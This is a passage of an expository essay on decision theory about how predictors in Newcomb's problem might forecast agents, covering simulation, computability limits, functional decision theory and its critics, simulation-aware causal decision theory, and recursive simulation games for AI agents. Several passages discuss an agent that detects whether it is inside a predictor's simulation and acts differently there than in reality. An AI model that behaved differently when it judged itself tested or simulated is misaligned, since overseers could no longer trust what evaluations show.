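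Or the predictor could rely on a statistical regularity. If one programmer's entries nearly always cooperate and a rival's nearly always defect, the predictor can forecast from the programmer's name without opening the file. It will be wrong whenever either programmer does something unusual, but its accuracy could still be well above the 0.6 at which an EDT agent cooperates.

| Method | Work needed when the forecast is due | When it fails |
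|---|---|---|
| Running the program | About a million steps | There isn't enough time |
| Proving what it outputs | A few steps | The predictor can't find a short proof |
| Looking the answer up | One step | The program isn't in the table |
| Using a regularity | One step | The program is an exception |

The proof was easy because the program's last line does not depend on the loop. Suppose instead that the program cooperates if the final number is even and defects if it is odd. Each pass squares the number and adds 1, which turns an odd number even and an even number odd. The number starts at 7 and a million is an even number of passes, so the final number is odd and the program defects.

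Suppose instead that the program cooperates only if the final number is above 5,000. Knowing whether the number is odd or even no longer helps, but there are only ten thousand possible values, so the sequence must repeat. The number is 8901 after 8 passes and again after 14, so from the eighth pass on it cycles through six values: 8901, 7802, 1205, 2026, 4677 and 4330. The remaining 999,992 passes make 166,665 full cycles and 2 more passes. The predictor can therefore run just 14 passes and prove that the final number is 1205, which means the program defects.

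A further change removes the shortcut for most predictors. The program now squares a number a million times, each time keeping the remainder after division by a fixed 600-digit number, the product of two large primes. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed a puzzle of this kind in 1996 to lock a message for a chosen length of time. Nobody knows how to compute the result quickly without the two primes, but anyone who has them needs only a few thousand multiplications. Whether a predictor has to run a program can therefore depend on what the predictor knows as well as on the program.

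### Three meanings of "simulates"

People use "simulates" for three relations between a predictor and an agent. In the strict sense, the predictor reproduces the agent's intermediate steps, so it goes through 7, 50, 2501 and all the numbers that follow. In a looser sense, it computes the same function as the agent, reaching the same answer in the same situation by any method. In the loosest sense, its forecast only has to correlate with what the agent does.

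| Predictor or process | Reproduces the steps | Computes the same function | Correlates with the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Watches a replica of Lewis | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proves what the program does | No | Yes | Yes |
| Looks up the result of an earlier run | No | Yes, for the cases in the table | Yes |
| Goes by the programmer's name | No | No | Yes |
| Lesion that causes a taste for smoking | No | No | Yes |

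Predicting an agent's choice from a table of earlier results is a borderline case of simulation. The predictor only reads an entry, but someone else reproduced the agent's steps to fill it in.

A predictor can forecast an agent's choice correctly without computing the same function as the agent. Suppose a predictor goes only by nationality and forecasts that Scots take one box, and a Scot does so. Their outputs match in this situation, but if the transparent box held $2 million instead of $1,000, the Scot would take both boxes and the predictor would still forecast one. A predictor that had worked through the Scot's reasoning would forecast both.

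"Simulation" here always has the strict sense. Predicting an agent doesn't require simulating it in that sense, as the looping program proves. Most of the disagreement is about whether people are like the looping program, and whether it matters to your choice which of the three relations holds.

### What computability theory shows

Some readers of Newcomb's problem suspect that a reliable predictor is mathematically impossible. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program eventually stops. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends this to every question about what programs compute, except those with the same answer for all programs.

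No method can determine, for every program, whether it cooperates. For any program P, we can write a second program that runs P, ignores its result and then cooperates. The second program cooperates exactly when P stops. A method that could determine whether any given program cooperates could therefore also determine whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

The looping program has this form, and we predicted it easily. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it does not rule out easy proofs about many of them. The halting problem also does not arise for an agent that must decide within a fixed time. If a program always answers within a million steps, a predictor can run it for a million steps and read off the answer.

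The predictor still has to finish before the agent does. Neal imagines a simulation that runs faster than real life. He suggests in a footnote that, if this isn't possible, the predictor could slow down time for the participant with a strong gravitational field.

Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965 that a computer can solve some problems in a given amount of time but not in much less. The idea behind this result, the time hierarchy theorem, also applies to a game against a predictor. An agent that receives the predictor's code can run it for up to a million steps to see what it forecasts about the agent, and then do the opposite. Any predictor that finishes within a million steps gets this agent wrong, so a correct one has to run for more steps and needs a faster computer than the agent's to finish first. This agent falsifies the forecast as the one in the transparent-box problem did, but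 it computes the forecast instead of seeing it in the boxes.

So some decision procedures have no large shortcut. But the theorem concerns a procedure's answers to all its possible inputs. For any single input, there is a quick predictor that has the right answer written into it. A fast predictor might also be right about most inputs, and an accuracy of 0.6 is enough for an EDT agent. Even a predictor that is no faster than the agent might do a different calculation.

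Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the quickest way to find out where it ends is to go through it. He thinks such processes are common in nature, but it is hard to prove that any particular process is one of them. Even for the million squarings, the only evidence of irreducibility is that nobody has found a shortcut that works without the primes. Nobody has shown that human deliberation is irreducible either.

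### Does near-perfect prediction of people need simulation?

Neal argues in five steps that a predictor could be moderately accurate by sorting people into categories, but that near-perfect accuracy seems to require simulating their thoughts.

1. A predictor with an accuracy of about 0.9999 has to be right about almost everyone, including people whose thoughts about the choice vary a great deal.
2. Small events can settle what such people do. An old memory may or may not surface, or a pencil lead may break in the middle of a calculation.
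3. To foresee these events, the predictor needs detailed data about the person's brain, perhaps down to the strengths of individual synapses, and about the room.
4. Data this detailed will differ greatly from the data on anyone the predictor has examined before, so it can't use general patterns to turn them into a forecast.
5. The predictor therefore has to work out what this brain will do in this room, which means simulating the person's thoughts.

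The first step depends on who takes part. An accuracy of 0.9999 allows one wrong forecast in 10,000. If the predictor does no better than a coin toss on people whose choices depend on such accidents, those people can make up at most 1 in 5,000 participants. The proportion is probably much higher among ordinary people, but we could choose participants to make it lower.

Near-perfect prediction of people doesn't always require simulation. Suppose we invite only philosophers who have spent decades defending one-boxing or two-boxing in print. A predictor could read their papers and correctly predict nearly all of their choices without any data about their brains. Neal remarks that people persist in mistaken views about decision theory for decades, despite careful thought. The group includes careful thinkers and people who make each choice, as he requires. He excludes the case where everyone makes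 the same choice, which would be trivial to predict.

Neal replies, with good reason, that this isn't a proper Newcomb problem. A philosopher who has always defended two-boxing knows what the predictor has read, so she can infer that the opaque box is almost certainly empty. The predictor may be right about 9,999 participants in 10,000, but if she took one box, its forecast would almost certainly be wrong. Neal's conditions require that nothing she knows about herself should make such a difference to the predictor's accuracy. Taking both boxes is also her best choice under EDT, so the theories no longer disagree about the case.

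The example therefore refutes the general claim about predicting people but leaves a narrower, more plausible one, that near-perfect accuracy requires simulation when participants can't foresee the forecast themselves. To know how a broken pencil lead will affect someone's choice, you have to know what they were calculating when it broke, and it is hard to see how to find that out without following their thoughts. But Neal doesn't prove that a predictor with enough data must reproduce those thoughts rather than predict their result more directly. The looping program's intermediate steps also seem to matter, but someone who notices that the number repeats can skip them.

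Simulation might not be accurate enough either. The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics implies that nobody can make a perfect copy of a person's physical state, whereas in classical physics a predictor could in principle measure the person as precisely as it liked without disturbing them. Neal says it is an open empirical question whether thinking depends only on coarser features that a predictor could measure. He guesses that we could in principle create a conscious being quite like the participant, but that for some participants it would have a significant chance of choosing differently. Perhaps no method could predict those people's choices almost perfectly.

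These physical limits don't apply to a program on an ordinary digital computer. If the program's surroundings are also digital, the predictor can copy both exactly, run the copy on a faster machine and get a perfect forecast. Neal doesn't count this as the standard problem, which is about how humans should choose. Dai's game among programs, which led to RickJS's objection, is a digital case of this kind.

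### FDT's same-function criterion

FDT does not require the predictor to simulate the agent. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) assumes that the predictor builds a representation of the agent, which could be a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. If the representation and the agent compute the same function, the forecast and the choice both depend on that function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "subjunctive dependence" to distinguish it from causal dependence and correlation. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), published in *The Journal of Philosophy*, states the theory using the same notion.

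Yudkowsky's comparison with two calculators also allows for error. A cosmic ray might disrupt one of them, so the first calculator's display doesn't make the second's completely certain. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say that an imperfect predictor's errors weaken the dependence without removing it.

Running the agent's program and proving what it outputs both meet the criterion. A table of the program's outputs meets it if the entries come from earlier runs, since a different output would have produced a different entry. A forecast based on the programmer's name doesn't meet it.

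To explain why it matters how the predictor works, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a CDT agent that can bind itself in advance. Before the predictor examines it, the agent would commit to taking one box, because this would make the predictor more likely to fill that box. But in the smoking lesion problem, it would refuse to bind itself against smoking, since abstaining wouldn't remove the lesion. They conclude that predictors and lesions must differ in some way that matters to the decision.

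The argument shows that it matters whether the forecast responds to the agent's policy, which is not quite the difference in the criterion. A CDT agent would sign if the predictor was going to notice the commitment, however the predictor makes its forecast. For example, the agent would sign if the predictor planned only to check a public register of commitments, which involves no model of the agent's decision procedure. Computing the same function is one way for a forecast to respond to the agent's policy.

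### Supposing that a function had a different output

To apply the criterion, an FDT agent has to suppose that its decision function returned something else. If the function returns "cooperate", supposing that it returned something else is supposing a mathematical impossibility, like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible premise a counterpossible. Kocurek points out in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that FDT needs a theory of such conditionals and that even its proponents admit they lack a satisfactory one.

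Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, explains why this gap is serious. When mathematicians suppose something false, they accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. If FDT agents reasoned this way, supposing that their function recommended two-boxing would let them conclude that the opaque box was empty, that it held a million and that it held a round square. The agent needs some way to draw the first conclusion without the others. It is also unclear what the agent should hold fixed. Supposing that its function answers this problem differently might or might not change the function's answers to other problems. Schwarz worries that FDT could recommend an act in this problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

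He suggests a simpler supposition, that I am the kind of agent who makes this choice in this problem. This is possible, since such agents could exist. For the looping program, we would suppose that its last line was an instruction to defect. A predictor that read the code, ran the program or had recorded an earlier run would then have forecast defection, while one that went by the programmer's name would have made the same forecast as before. This gives the division FDT requires without any impossible arithmetic.

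But it may not give FDT. Schwarz thinks FDT agents have to suppose a change in what the theory recommends to everyone who follows it, not only in themselves, and he argues that this can lead to strange results. In his example, you are deciding whether to have a child, which you know would make your life miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore tells you to have the child, although your decision can't affect whether your father had one.

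A commenter replied that if every ancestor had reasoned like this, the story would lead to an infinite regress and a contradiction. Schwarz answered that he never meant the link between the generations to be certain, so nothing in the case is impossible. He also could see no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in this case. The example seems a fair objection to the same-function criterion. Under that criterion, a copy of your decision function counts wherever it runs, so your father's decision counts as much as a predictor's model. Schwarz's own supposition avoids the result, because your father's choice doesn't depend on what kind of agent you are.

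The gap was still in dispute in June 2026, when the blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argued that FDT is too underspecified to make any real recommendations. The reply, *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, defended FDT's verdicts but left the question of these conditionals to others, which concedes much of the objection.

### From nationality to a model of the agent

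MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that most predictors wouldn't meet the criterion. A predictor might go by nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. It might know how you acted in the past, or have painted the transparent box your favourite colour so that you will struggle to leave it. None of these methods involves running or representing your decision procedure. FDT will then treat the prediction as merely correlated with your choice and recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does.

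FDT's defenders could accept this, as MacAskill reports Abram Demski suggested to him. MacAskill thinks this concedes a lot, because the intuition for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. He is right about the argument that most one-boxers leave with a million dollars, which applies to any accurate predictor. But a reader drawn to one-boxing in the abstract may feel differently on learning that the predictor only looked at a passport.

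MacAskill's next objection is that FDT's advice must change abruptly. Suppose a physical condition, like the lesion, makes people more likely to take one box and also puts money in the box. Under FDT, you should take both. Now suppose instead that another agent looks for the condition and puts the money in the box for people who have it. This agent might be too simple to understand what it is doing, or it might understand partly or fully. Somewhere along this series, the agent must start to count as a predictor under FDT, rather than as part of a causal process. MacAskill also imagines making the physical condition gradually more complicated until it resembles a predictor. In both series, a tiny physical change would at some point reverse what you ought to do, which he finds very implausible.

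An abrupt change of advice isn't a fault in itself. EDT's advice in the running dilemma changes when the predictor's accuracy passes 0.6. This is harmless because cooperating and defecting are equally good at 0.6 and nearly equally good just above or below it.

FDT can behave in the same way if the agent is unsure which kind of predictor it faces. Suppose that with probability w a matching predictor uses a perfect model of your decision procedure. Otherwise it goes by nationality and cooperates with probability q, whatever your procedure is. For an FDT agent, cooperating is worth

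5w + 5q(1 − w),

and defecting is worth

w + (1 + 5q)(1 − w).

The difference is 5w − 1, so the agent cooperates if w is above 0.2. By the same calculation, an FDT agent in Newcomb's problem takes one box if the probability that the predictor has modelled it is above 0.001.

This doesn't fully answer MacAskill. In his series, you may know exactly how the predictor works and still not know whether it counts as computing your function. A probability can represent that uncertainty only if there is a fact to be uncertain about. Alternatively, the dependence could come in degrees, so that a rough model of you counts for less than a good one. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest this when they say that errors weaken the dependence, but they don't say how to measure it for two procedures that are only roughly alike, the case Drescher worried about in 2009.

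MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about whether a predictor runs your algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If its minus sign means what ours does, it works out the sum and then outputs the negative. If its minus sign has the opposite meaning, it runs the same algorithm as ours. The physical processes don't settle which reading is right. So even when a predictor simulates you, whether it runs your algorithm depends on how we choose to read its symbols. A looser account of computation would count too many things as running your algorithm. Part of the US economy might happen to match your decision procedure, and an FDT agent would then have to imagine the economy changing with its choice.

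### A test based on what the agent can use

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post from July 2026, compares algorithms only by their inputs and outputs, instead of defining when two algorithms are the same. Two functions match if we can relabel the inputs and outputs of one to get the other. The relabelling may cover only some inputs, and it may group many physical events under one label, such as all the ways of taking both boxes. The foreign calculator then matches ours, because we can relabel its outputs by adding or removing a minus sign.

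The post also requires that the agent understand the match well enough to gain by acting on it. This excludes a resemblance between a person's brain and the US economy, because nobody has found a way for the person to profit from it. If the agent finds no match it can exploit, it follows CDT.

The post also accepts the abrupt changes that MacAskill finds implausible, and adds more of them. If the predictor goes by nationality, the agent takes both boxes, because its choice of policy can't change where it comes from. A Scot who takes one box is simply making a mistake. As Scots realise this, they can take both boxes while the predictor still expects them to take one, and leave with $1,001,000. (This can't last if the predictor keeps its records up to date, since the regularity it relies on would disappear.)

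The next case is a shrewd human predictor who judges people by gut feeling. The agent would like to convey that it will take one box if the predictor is perceptive enough to recognize this policy, and both boxes otherwise. It is hard to get this across to such a predictor, so the agent will usually take both boxes, and the predictor will usually expect it to. If the predictor instead runs a full simulation of the agent, the agent takes one box.

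On this view, the advice changes when the agent gains or loses a way to influence the forecast through its policy. That is a better reason for the advice to change than a change in what counts as the same algorithm. At least with programs, we can also test for this influence by giving the agent a different policy and seeing whether the forecast changes. For example, a rock-paper-scissors predictor that looks only at your last few moves doesn't run your decision procedure and may not represent it at all, but its forecasts depend on how you play. The post's agent would notice that it was losing to this predictor more often than it had expected from CDT, and might refuse to play.

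One drawback is that an agent has to find the match before it can use it. The post admits that this can be arbitrarily difficult and that agents with different abilities will make different choices. It also lets the person who describes the problem tell the agent which matches exist, for example by saying that the predictor is perfect. This is a sensitive point, as the post says, because judging whether a forecast would respond to a change of policy was the hard part of the original theory. But whether a forecast would respond is an ordinary question about how the predictor works, and we can often answer it without knowing what would follow if arithmetic were different.

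The last case in the post is an agent that can tell whether it is inside the predictor's simulation. It takes one box in the simulation and both boxes in reality, so it collects $1,001,000 even though the predictor has simulated it in full. To prevent this, the predictor has to make the simulation so convincing that the agent can't tell whether it is the original or the copy.

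## What follows if the agent might be the simulation

If you can't tell whether you are the original or the predictor's copy, you don't know what your choice will cause. The original's choice decides only which boxes it takes home, while the copy's choice decides whether the predictor puts a million dollars in the real opaque box. A CDT agent takes both boxes when it is sure the forecast has already been made, but it may take only one if it might be the copy on which the forecast depends.

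Scott Aaronson made this argument in a 2005 blog post. Neal made it in a 2006 paper and worked it out in more detail in 2026. Neal finds it strange that other writers, including Lewis with his replica, described the predictor as simulating people without noticing that the participant might be the simulation.

A mathematics student later reached the same idea independently in the forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* and set out the order of events in reply to a critic. Omega scans a participant, runs a copy and tells the copy that the boxes are already filled, which is false for the copy. Omega bases its forecast on the copy's choice and only then shows the original participant the real boxes.

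Every cause in this story comes before its effect, because only the copy's choice influences the forecast. The only unusual feature is that you don't know whether you are the copy or the original. Another commenter compared this to knowing that you are descended from a famous person but not whether you are a grandchild or a great-grandchild. CDT can handle that sort of ignorance, so the critic's objection that a theory is no longer CDT if it lets a choice affect an earlier prediction seems to fail.

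### The gain from one simulation

Suppose the predictor runs one simulation of you and acts on the result. You think you are equally likely to be the original or the simulation, and either way you want the original to do well. The table shows how your choice affects the original's payoff.

| Your choice | If you are the original | If you are the copy |
|---|---|---|
| One box instead of two | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 |
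| Cooperating instead of defecting in the running dilemma | −1 | +5 |

The 5 is the value of a matching predictor's cooperation. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box therefore gains

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500,

and in the running dilemma, cooperating gains

0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.

So a CDT agent takes one box and cooperates, even if it thinks it is probably the original. Cooperating has the higher expected value if the probability of being the copy is above 1/6, and taking one box does if that probability is above about 1/1,000.

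When the simulation is almost perfect, EDT gives a gain of nearly $999,000, about twice CDT's figure. Neal explains that CDT counts only what one of you causes, while EDT also counts the other's likely choice. FDT also gives the larger figure, but for a different reason. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that theories like FDT let one decision influence both the act and the forecast. Under the simulation argument, you influence only one of the two.

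Neal's gain of $499,500 is the same at any accuracy, because he assumes that the predictor goes wrong only when the copy and the original choose differently. The copy's choice still settles what goes in the box. But he also mentions a careless assistant who sometimes fills the boxes wrongly. If the assistant is the only source of error, a copy that cooperates in the running dilemma raises the chance that the predictor cooperates from 1 − r to r. The gain from cooperating is then

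0.5 × 5(2r − 1) − 0.5 × 1,

which is positive only if r is above 0.6. So in this case a CDT agent needs the same accuracy as an EDT agent does.

### Whether you could be the copy

Neal assumes that consciousness depends on how a system functions, not on what it is made of. A detailed enough simulation of you would then be conscious, and nothing in its experience would reveal that it was a simulation. Some philosophers think such a simulation might be a "zombie", which behaves like a person but experiences nothing. If it were, you could infer that you are the original from the fact that you experience anything. Neal thinks you should then take both boxes, as you should when the predictor sorts people into categories, though he doesn't argue for this.

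If you were certain that you weren't a zombie and took both boxes for that reason, you would leave with only $1,000, even if you were right. The zombie simulation goes through the same steps of reasoning as you do, including the step from "I am conscious" to "I am the original", so it also takes both boxes, and the predictor leaves your opaque box empty.

For a computer program, we can set aside consciousness and ask whether the program's inputs differ between the simulation and reality. If they don't, the program cannot behave differently in the two. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that AI agents can't tell the two apart in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), but they acknowledge the objection that a capable agent might expose the simulation by running a randomly chosen experiment.

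Doubt about whether you are the original or the simulation also conflicts with Neal's own conditions for a Newcomb problem, which require you to be sure of the set-up. He accepts that a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor may be impossible if we insist on those conditions. He also leaves out the possibility that Omega has invented the whole situation, with no original and no money. That possibility wouldn't change which choice is better for someone who cares only about the original's payoff, because neither choice achieves anything if there is no original.

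### How likely you are to be the copy

Neal sets the probability at one half because nothing you know, including what you decide, favours being the original over being the copy. This assumes that we can count copies. He leaves open whether a program running on two computers makes two conscious beings or one, and how to count a single computer that does every operation twice to catch errors. These questions hardly matter in Newcomb's problem, where a probability of 1/1,000 is enough, but they could matter when the stakes are as close as they are in the running dilemma.

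The probability is more controversial when the predictor might not simulate you. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it simulates you and follows the result. On heads, it fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random. It is right every time after tails and half the time after heads, so its accuracy is 0.75.

This has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake someone once or twice depending on a coin toss, erase her memory of any earlier waking, and ask her how likely heads is. Philosophers called halfers would say that you would have faced the boxes whichever way the coin landed, so you have learned nothing about it. Tails keeps its probability of 1/2, split equally between being the original and being the copy, so the probability of being the copy is 1/4. Thirders give equal weight to the three positions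 you might be in (the original after heads, the original after tails and the copy after tails), so they put the probability of being the copy at 1/3.

Both take one box, but they can disagree in the running dilemma. Suppose the predictor simulates you with probability 0.3 and otherwise cooperates or defects at random, so its accuracy is 0.65. For a halfer, the probability of being the copy is 0.15, and cooperating gains

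0.15 × 5 − 0.85 × 1 = −0.1.

For a thirder, the probability of being the simulation is 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23, and the expected gain from cooperating is about 0.38. So under CDT a thirder cooperates and a halfer defects. With this kind of predictor, the thirder cooperates whenever the accuracy is above 0.6, as an EDT agent would, but the halfer cooperates only when it is above two thirds.

### Whether the copy cares about the original

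The predictor will presumably shut the copy down soon after it chooses. If the copy doesn't care what happens to the original, its choice makes no difference to it. You should then decide as though you were the original, and Neal agrees that under CDT you would take both boxes. In the running dilemma, the expected gain from cooperating falls from 2 to −0.5.

Neal finds this indifference bizarre, since the copy's thoughts are almost identical to the original's and it can never be sure that it isn't the original. He doubts that it is even coherent, because who "I" am changes from minute to minute, and someone who cared only about the present "me" would have no reason to care about their own future. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* admits that the argument may fail here, but suggests that anyone designing an agent would want its copies to care about the original.

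However, decision theories usually take an agent's preferences as given, and an agent may be selfish. If CDT recommends taking one box only when the agent cares about its copies, the argument depends on the agent's values as well as on CDT. But the copy doesn't need to care much about the original. Suppose it values each unit of the original's payoff at a fraction k of a unit of its own. In the running dilemma, cooperating then gains 0.5 × 5k − 0.5, which is positive if k is above 1/5. In Newcomb's problem, k only has to be above 1/1,000.

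### When there is no copy to be

The argument also requires the predictor to run a simulation that might be you. A predictor that proves what you will do, or goes by your genes, may not run one. As the looping program showed, a reliable predictor is not always a reliable simulator. The student claims that it almost certainly is, because otherwise people could base their choices on whatever mental process it failed to follow.

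The twin prisoner's dilemma is a harder case for CDT. Two identical programs with identical inputs play the running dilemma in separate rooms, and each cares only about its own payoff. They must make the same move, so each gets 5 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. Each program may be unsure which room it is in, but in neither room does its move affect the other's, so a CDT agent defects and gets 1. If each program cared as much about the other's payoff as about its own, CDT would tell both to cooperate, but then neither would have any reason to defect. Anyone who thinks that selfish twins should obviously cooperate will conclude that CDT gives the wrong answer even when agents are unsure who they are.

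Neal thinks it is rational for selfish players to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, but the two embezzlers in his example merely come from the same population. They might easily make different moves, so defecting is less obviously a mistake.

He has a better reply about Newcomb's problem. Taking one box is most attractive when the predictor is nearly perfect, which people usually count in favour of EDT. If only simulation can make a predictor that good, CDT also recommends one box in those cases, so the appeal of taking one box there doesn't favour either theory. But a person who had played a hundred practice rounds with toy money, and had found the opaque box full whenever they took it alone, would probably take it alone when the money was real, without first asking how Omega made its forecasts. Doubt about whether they are a copy can justify their choice in some cases, but it doesn't seem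 to be what persuades them.

### Three simulations and a majority

If simulations are unreliable, a predictor might run several and go with the majority. Neal works through a case with three. He considers only participants who randomise deliberately and assumes that the original and all three copies take one box with the same probability p, each independently of the others. At least two of the copies then take one box with probability

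q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³,

and the original can expect

$1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p).

The original's expected payoff is highest, at $1,000,000.08, when p is about 0.99983. At that rate, the original takes both boxes about once in 6,000 times, which adds about 17 cents on average. The predictor leaves the opaque box empty only if at least two copies take both boxes, which is so rare that it costs the original about 8 cents on average.

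You would reach the same value of p without knowing which of the four you were. The probability that you are the original is 1/4, and taking one box then costs you $1,000. The probability that you are a copy is 3/4, but your choice then matters only if the other two copies disagree, which they do with probability 2p(1 − p). The expected gain from taking one box is therefore

−(1/4) × $1,000 + (3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000.

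If you were certain that the others would take one box, p would be 1 and the gain from taking one box would be −$250, so you would do better to take both. Always taking one box therefore can't be a stable plan for a CDT agent. When p is 0.99983, the gain is zero and you are content to randomise. At a slightly higher p, the gain would be negative and you would become less inclined to take one box, while at a slightly lower p you would become more inclined to.

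The gain is only eight cents, but Neal thinks it refutes the idea that the original and its copies are a single person who must always make the same choice. Randomising gains more when the stakes are closer in size. By the same method, the best plan in the running dilemma is to cooperate about 96.5% of the time, which pays 5.017 on average instead of 5.

But CDT has a second stable plan here. If you expect the other three to take both boxes, your own choice can't change the majority, so you take both too, and the original leaves with $1,000. This can't happen with a single simulation, where taking one box gains $499,500 whatever you expect the other to do.

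### Whether the right beliefs can always rescue CDT

To test how far this approach extends, Cooper and colleagues start from the policy that is best in advance, meaning the one with the highest expected payoff given how other players' behaviour depends on your policy. They ask whether some set of beliefs about who you might be would make that policy "ratifiable" for a CDT agent, meaning that an agent who expects to follow it sees no gain in departing from it on a single occasion. Piccione and Rubinstein showed in 1997 that the best policy is always ratifiable if the other players are all exact copies of the agent and the agent is a thirder.

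The new paper extends this to players who only resemble the agent. In its main example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0. Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the first occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

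Theodora would behave this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea on each occasion, copied the majority's choice five times in six and did the opposite otherwise. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so a thirder in Dorothea's position would put the probability of being the real one at 1/7.

With these beliefs, CDT permits Dorothea to follow the best policy but doesn't ensure that she will. The best policy is to cooperate about 88% of the time, which yields about 2.19. CDT also permits her always to defect, which yields 2.08, and to cooperate about 36% of the time, which yields 1.68 and is the worst policy available. It permits all three because a policy is ratifiable exactly when no small shift towards another act would increase its value at the margin. This condition holds at the worst policy as well as the best, because the slope of the value is zero at both.

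Cooper and colleagues also show how to find suitable beliefs when no simulation reproduces the dependence exactly, if the other player's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy. In a second version of the example, medication makes Dorothea choose at random a fifth of the time, and Theodora's probability of cooperating involves a square root, which no fixed number of simulations can reproduce. Always cooperating is now the best policy, and Dorothea can still justify it if she thinks there is a 5/6 probability that she is Theodora on one of her two occasions.

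This approach covers predictors and twins who run no simulations, but it requires beliefs that are hard to accept. In an example Cooper and colleagues mention, Dorothea can see that her shoes are blue and knows that her twin Theodora's are red. She would ordinarily be certain that she isn't Theodora, but to make the best policy ratifiable, she may have to treat being Theodora as possible. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that is sure to act as the agent does, whatever it observes. An FDT agent reasons in much the same way about its decision procedure, so this version of CDT may have given up what distinguished it from FDT.

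Even beliefs as flexible as these can fail if the other player's behaviour jumps suddenly as the agent's policy changes. For example, a predictor might read your exact odds and fill the opaque box only if you were at least 50% likely to take one box. Cooper and colleagues prove that when such jumps are possible, there is a problem with a single best policy that no reasonable set of beliefs can make ratifiable. By "reasonable" they mean that the agent never thinks it might be in a situation that has no chance of arising, and always allows that it might be an exact copy of itself whenever such a copy might exist.

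### Players who watch a simulation together

Doubt about being simulated can also support cooperation between two players when neither is a predictor. Kovarik and colleagues imagine two AI agents in a prisoner's dilemma who first watch a simulation of themselves playing it. Only the real agents' moves affect the payoffs. One simulation isn't enough to support cooperation. Agents who have just watched it know that they are real and that the other's move can't respond to theirs, so they defect whatever they saw.

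Now suppose the simulated agents also watch a simulation before they move, and so on down. To end the chain, the device rejects each request to simulate with some small probability, say 1%. The agents at the lowest level see nothing and move first. Agents at each higher level watch the level below and then move, up to the real agents. Each agent knows how many levels are below it but not whether there are any above.

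Both agents can then adopt the policy of cooperating unless they have seen a defection at some level below, in which case they defect. An agent's probability of being real is 1%, however many levels it has watched. In the running dilemma, defecting when everyone below has cooperated gains 1 if the agent is real. If the agent is simulated, every pair above it sees the defection and defects too, so the real payoff falls from 5 to 1. The expected gain from defecting is

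0.01 × 1 − 0.99 × 4 = −3.95,

so neither agent has a reason to defect. By the same calculation, cooperation is stable whenever the chance that the device runs each simulation is above 20%.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to playing the dilemma repeatedly, with a fixed chance of another round after each one. The lowest simulation corresponds to the first round and reality to the last. The arrangement therefore shares the weaknesses of repeated games as well as their strengths. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and so are unfair bargains, such as one in which an agent must let the other exploit it whenever the number of simulations below it is divisible by ten.

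This argument avoids some of the difficulties with Newcomb's problem. Thirders and most halfers agree on the probabilities, because an agent knows how many levels it has watched and only one level of the game matches that number. Each agent cooperates because the other may see what it does, so the agents don't have to favour one-boxing. The argument still assumes that simulated agents care about the real payoff, but Kovarik and colleagues think this is natural for AI agents, whose designers want results in the real world and can instruct them accordingly.

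## How much a predictor learns from knowing who the agent is

Most predictors know far less about an agent than a simulation would reveal. They may know who wrote a program, what a person studied, or how she behaved an hour ago. Such facts help them predict a choice only to the extent that agents who share them choose alike.

### Measuring a leak

Information leakage is the amount by which an observation improves an observer's chance of guessing something hidden. Suppose Ann and Ben each wrote half the programs in a tournament. Of Ann's programs, 80% cooperate, and of Ben's, 80% defect. A guesser who can't see the programmer's name is right half the time, and one who can see it is right 80% of the time, so the leakage is 30 percentage points.

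This measure misses information that doesn't change the guess. If 90% of Ann's programs cooperated and 60% of Ben's did, the guesser would forecast cooperation for every program and be right 75% of the time, with or without the name. But the name still tells us something about the choice. To measure this, we start with the uncertainty, or entropy, of a choice that goes one way with probability p:

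h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy h(p) measures uncertainty about a choice between two options, one of which has probability p. It is 1 bit when the options are equally likely and 0 when the choice is certain. The mutual information between an observation and a choice is the average amount by which the observation reduces this uncertainty. In the first tournament, the agent's name reduces it from 1 bit to h(0.8), or 0.72 bits, so the name carries 0.28 bits about the choice. In the second, the name carries about 0.09 bits, although it never changes the best guess.

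### How many bits an accuracy needs

By the data-processing inequality, a forecast that depends on the choice only through some observation can't carry more information about the choice than the observation does. A predictor that sees only Ann's name can therefore get at most 0.28 bits of information about her choice, however long it computes. The source code of a program that never randomises contains complete information about its choice, but the predictor may not have time to work out the choice.

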